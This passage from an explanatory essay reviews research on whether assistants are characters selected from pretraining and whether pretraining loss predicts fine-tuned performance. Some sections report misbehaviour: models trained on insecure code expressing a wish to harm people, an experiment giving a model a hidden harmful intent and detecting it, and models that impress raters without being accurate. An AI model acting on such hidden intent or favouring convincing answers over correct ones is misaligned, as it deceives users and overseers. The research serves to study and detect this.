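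Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began, surprisingly, to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that inserting security flaws is evidence of a malicious character. The same training doesn't make the model broadly malicious if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful character would also do what the user asked.

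Other evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to reward. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors", as a human character naturally would.

Studies of activations also suggest that post-training reuses what pretraining built. Lu and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in the activations that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base versions of those models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for character traits from early pretraining checkpoints still steer the model after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work equally well on base and instruction-tuned models. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*,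 Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2 32B's representations before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, similarity stayed above 0.98 until the last layers, where it fell to about 0.94.

These studies are stronger evidence that the character comes from pretraining than that its understanding of users does. A trait such as cheerfulness isn't a model of what a user wants, and none of the studies measured prediction loss.

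Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character. They add that researchers may find reused representations easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards reuse. Some of what models learn in post-training does seem to be new. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Donoway and colleagues in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like any character in the pretraining text.

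One of their experiments counts against the strictest version. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the message from just before the result. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88% to the outcome leading to the task it likes and 1% to the other. The base model usually gave each about 50%. If training had changed only a pure predictor's beliefs about the Assistant, its prediction for a coin the user is flipping should have stayed the same.

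The account may also be too flexible. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the code experiment had left the models harmless in other ways, a supporter could have said that the account predicted this too. The fair test is whether training makes malice more likely. Training on insecure code did, but predictions made in advance would be more convincing than explanations of known results. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the account to three alignment techniques and argues that what each one achieves depends on how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, which the account leaves open.

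### Following intent or portraying someone who does

If post-training selects a helpful character, an assistant might only be portraying someone who does what users want. This often makes no practical difference, because a good recipe works regardless of who seems to have written it. It matters when the most believable reply from a helpful character isn't the one that would help the user most.

Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may not know any better, and an assistant's mistakes could arise in the same two ways. Researchers could test for the first kind by collecting questions that a helpful person would probably get wrong, but that a probe or a different prompt shows the model can answer. An assistant that follows intent should answer these correctly, while one that only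 portrays a helpful person should often give the believable wrong answer, much as Maia-2 represents a threat on the chessboard and still predicts that a weak player will miss it.

A simpler test is to give assistants tasks where a program can catch mistakes that a user would miss. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT would fail it, since they impressed crowd workers without becoming more accurate. Developers could also train on these tasks, because rewarding answers that pass a program's checks favours correct answers over merely convincing ones.

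Neither test would catch a character that helps for some other reason and would stop if circumstances changed. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) looked for signs of such a character in ordinary replies. The assistant version of Olmo 3 7B answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. In some runs, a hidden prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user, but also stated that it had no opportunity to do so and should be helpful, harmless and honest. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious.

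Amram then had the base model calculate how probable each remaining answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a description of an ordinary one. With the evidence from 30 answers added together, a set from the secretly harmful version scored higher than a set from the ordinary version 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The assistant model, shown both prompts and asked which had produced each answer, scored only 36%, and GPT-4.1 scored 48%. The base model's result matched a prediction of the persona selection model that could have turned out wrong. It also shows that a base model's next-token probabilities can carry information about a writer's hidden intention that asking an assistant directly doesn't reveal.

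The result is weaker evidence about sincerity. When Amram gave the secretly harmful version real opportunities to do harm, it was no more harmful than the ordinary one. The base model had therefore detected which character the prompt described, not how the assistant would behave. A better test would use assistants that differ in how they treat users when they have something to gain, and check whether the base model's scores on their ordinary replies predict which ones behave badly.

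## Whether pretraining loss forecasts performance after further training

Most studies of intent compare models by size or by stage of training. Several others measure pretraining loss and check how well it predicts performance on other tasks, before or after further training. If loss were a reliable predictor, a developer who wanted a good assistant could start from the base model with the lowest loss.

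### Equal loss, equal scores

The best evidence that loss predicts test performance comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The tests were 12 datasets covering factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun reference, exams and school maths.

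When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on a lot of text scored about the same as a large one trained on less if their losses were equal. Most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, also fell on a single curve. Larger models in the studies of intent might do better because of their extra capacity rather than their lower loss, but on these 12 datasets extra capacity made no visible difference once the loss was equal.

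On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in English and in Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. Some researchers suspect that such thresholds come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress, so Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the right exam answer. They found the same threshold. Average loss can therefore fall a long way before a model gets better at a particular task.

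None of the 12 datasets tests whether a model can infer what a speaker wants. The closest are probably the questions about what a pronoun refers to and those about what is likely to happen next in a scene. Inferring subtle intent might also have a loss threshold, which would fit the late improvement of the larger OLMo 2 models on false beliefs. But we can't use the figure of 2.2 to locate it, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. Du and colleagues tested only base models, using prompts, so their results concern what a model can do before post-training.

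### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also followed models through the later stages of training, using chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move of the solution was correct.

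Over the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at a reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, so a $B$ of 0.05 means a gain of five percentage points. Pretraining loss was a good predictor of the success rate at a given amount of compute. The slope $B$ also rose with the number of pretraining tokens, so models with more pretraining learned faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model for maths, using checkpoints from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

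This is encouraging because predicting human moves and finding the best move are different objectives. Human games are full of mistakes that a good predictor must also predict, yet training on them still helped models find the best move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves to which the models already gave high probability, but on hard ones it also brought out correct moves they had almost never chosen. However, a program can check a chess puzzle's single solution, while developers have no equally reliable way to tell whether a reply gave a user what they wanted.

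### Equal loss, different results

Two models can have the same loss and still differ in how useful they are for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, produced such models in three ways: continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, making the model larger, and changing the training algorithm. Their models learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, which differs slightly from predicting the next token. Some of the text came from an artificial grammar, so the researchers could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196, and train models to nearly that level.

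They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The table shows the percentage correct on two such tasks.

| | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities. It predicts perfectly, but it was the worst starting point for both tasks. Nobody would build a model like the last two, so these rows show what is possible rather than what usually happens. In a more ordinary comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a 330-million-parameter model on novels, with and without two standard settings that discourage overfitting. The loss was 1.85 either way, but after fine-tuning,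 accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews was 90.8% with the settings and 89.5% without them.

They explain these differences with the idea of a flat minimum. Loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of all the model's parameters. Training moves downhill. A flat minimum is the floor of a broad basin. A narrow gully can be just as deep, but the ground rises much more steeply around its lowest point. Training estimates the slope from small random samples of text, so the parameters keep jittering even at the bottom. Liu and colleagues prove that this jitter tends to move a model towards flatter ground. Among models with equal loss, those at flatter minima also did better on later tasks.

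Flatness could help because fine-tuning changes the parameters, and a model in a flat region of the loss surface loses less of what it learned in pretraining when they change. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of these tests kept the model's own parameters fixed and trained only the classifier. Liu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified artificial language, that among models with minimal loss, the flattest learns the most useful features.

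Their result on size seems to contradict Du and colleagues. Larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly equal loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three kinds of generated text. Du and colleagues reply that the theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, which large language models are not. They add that it concerns training on a new task rather than prompting. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the model trained on novels wasn't at the lowest possible loss either.

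### More pretraining, worse assistants

Longer pretraining lowers loss, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that it can make the fine-tuned assistant worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same set of conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on science questions. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare replies to users' instructions. Overall, the tuned 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed at the level of a tuned checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

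Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each checkpoint and averaged three runs, so a poor setting or bad luck probably don't explain the decline. They attribute it to growing sensitivity, meaning that a given change to a model's parameters does more damage the longer the model has trained. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models with more pretraining. As pretraining continued, the loss after adding noise therefore fell at first and then rose. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate often had the same effect.

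They also analyze a simplified linear network that learns one feature at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives the noise something more to damage. The loss after noise changes by

$$-\sigma^2 + 2d\gamma^2\sigma$$

where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 1. Learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss after noise by 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Beyond some point, every new feature costs more than it gains. If language models behave similarly, fine-tuning might undo the benefit of whatever a model learned last. That could include subtle inferences about intent, which contribute very little to loss, but nobody has tested this.

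The decline in performance after fine-tuning appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, or 2,500 tokens per parameter. It didn't appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Gentler fine-tuning can delay the decline, but it may also leave the model worse at the new task. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues controlled for this only in their small models.

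More pretraining can also improve a model in ways that appear only after fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze (2024) found this in *Amuro & Char* by fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B on several tasks. On some of these, including an entailment task, the base model never improved during pretraining.

### Settings that raise loss and help later

Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the model's loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with keeping the rate constant. The last column gives the change in average score on AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA after fine-tuning, relative to the best model trained with a falling rate.

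| | Lowest loss with a falling rate | Loss with a constant rate | Change in score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.360 | 2.431 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 1.992 | 2.119 | +1.1 |

The gains are small, but the differences in loss are large. With a constant learning rate, the larger model's loss was 6.4% higher, a bigger difference than doubling the parameters would normally make. The model still did slightly better after fine-tuning.

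Yano and colleagues attribute this to flatness, since the models pretrained with a falling learning rate ended up in regions of the loss landscape about two to three times as sharp. Another, simpler reason may be that the fine-tuning itself ended with a falling learning rate, so the other models could settle to a lower loss at that stage. If so, part of the difference in pretraining loss was temporary.

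Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied weight decay, another common setting, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. Han and colleagues trained five groups of models, with up to 4 billion parameters, at different weight decay strengths, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, mostly reasoning and common sense.

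In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the usual strength gave the lowest loss, 2.609. Strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but both models did noticeably better on reasoning after fine-tuning than the model trained at the usual strength. In four of the five groups, the strength that gave the lowest loss didn't give the best reasoning results. Lower loss still tended to go with better results within a group, although no group had more than ten models.

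Stronger weight decay also tended to make probes for sentiment and topic more accurate at every layer. A model can therefore predict text slightly worse but represent some properties of the text more clearly. It is unknown whether the same is true of a writer's intent.

Han and colleagues accept that lower loss may help more than adaptability in very large models with long training. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), their summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, lists the effect of scale among the open questions.

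### Choosing between two models

A developer with several candidate models of the same size needs to know which will be best after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the training objective, the mix of text and other settings. They fine-tuned every version and checked how often various measures picked the better of two models, over all 1,225 pairs. One measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and therefore ranks models in the same order. These are the percentages of correct picks for three kinds of task:

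| | Common sense | Questions with a document supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Prompted score on questions with a document | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Classifier combining five measures | 75 | 73 | 75 |

Perplexity picked the wrong model in 62–67% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The prompted score, measured by giving each model a few examples before any fine-tuning, was much more useful. The classifier did best on two of the three kinds of task, although Zeng and colleagues tested it on random subsets of the models. The classifier was right about 90% of the time when two models differed a lot after fine-tuning and close to chance when they barely differed. Perplexity became less accurate as the difference grew.

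Perplexity was right less than half the time, which is worse than an uninformative measure should do, probably because the models were trained on different objectives. Only 15 of the 50 trained purely on next-token prediction, and many of the others learned at least partly to fill in missing passages. Filling in passages seems to help with later fine-tuning but gives models less practice at next-token prediction, which perplexity measures. Among models trained on the same mix of text, the five that only predicted the next token had perplexities of 2.5 to 2.6 and scored about 70–71% on common sense after fine-tuning. The five that only filled in passages had perplexities of 2.6 to 3.3 and scored 70–75%.

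The result is therefore weaker evidence against comparing ordinary language models by loss than the error rates suggest. But it partly holds even without the other objectives. Among those five next-token models, which differed only in learning rate, the one with the lowest perplexity scored lowest, by about a percentage point.

### Why both sets of results can be right

Suppose each 0.1-nat reduction in loss adds two points to a model's score after fine-tuning, and training settings can add or subtract two points. If two models differ by 1 nat, the expected difference is 20 points, and no choice of settings can reverse it. If they differ by 0.01 nats, loss accounts for only 0.2 points, and the settings determine which model is better. Du and colleagues compared models over a wide range of losses, holding everything but size and amount of text nearly constant, while Zeng and colleagues compared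 models of one size trained in many ways.

The cause of a difference in loss matters as well as its size, as the 6.4% gap between the 8-billion-parameter models shows. More text and more parameters usually lower loss by letting a model learn more, and much of what it learns is useful on other tasks. A falling learning rate lowers loss partly by letting the model's weights settle, which can also happen later, during fine-tuning. Even extra text stops helping some small models when training is extremely long, as with OLMo-1B. Loss is therefore most informative when models share a training recipe and differ greatly in scale, and least informative when a developer is choosing between similar models or different recipes. The square-root bound on classification allows for cases in which the model with lower loss does worse.

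### What this means for following intent

Even these small differences in loss are large compared with what inferring intent contributes. The gap between the two OLMo 2 models with losses of 2.609 and 2.621 is about 0.017 bits per token. That is more than 40 times the amount a model would lower its loss by getting the odds right on every reply like Ben's, so it could easily hide a difference in how well the two models recognize a refusal. Du and colleagues' results suggest that a large fall in loss would improve inference of intent along with other abilities, but that is an extrapolation from tests of exam questions, facts and common sense.

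AlpacaEval is the most direct measure of intent-following in these studies because it scores replies to users' instructions. Springer and colleagues' AlpacaEval result is the clearest case of more pretraining leading to worse instruction-following. But the drop was modest, at 3% in a 1-billion-parameter model, and judge models can rate a reply's style above its substance, as GPT-4o did with the answers to maths problems. Yano and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, but they averaged its scores with those of two other tests.

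Sun and Dredze provide some evidence in the other direction. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on tasks written in one format, then tested them with the same format and with a plain-language instruction. Early checkpoints did well only with the familiar format. Later ones did about as well with the instruction, which suggests that pretraining had made them better at carrying out requests written in an unfamiliar form. But the models had already been fine-tuned on each task, so they needed little information from the instruction.

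In all these tests, the prompt more or less states what the user wants. None of the studies tests whether lower loss helps a fine-tuned model respond to what a user wants but hasn't stated, such as appreciation for a birdhouse they built as a birthday present. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning checkpoints of one model on the same data and seeing whether those that had lower loss on conversation reply better to such messages. They would need to tune the learning rate for each checkpoint, as Springer and colleagues did, or they could mistake the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate for a poor grasp of what people want.
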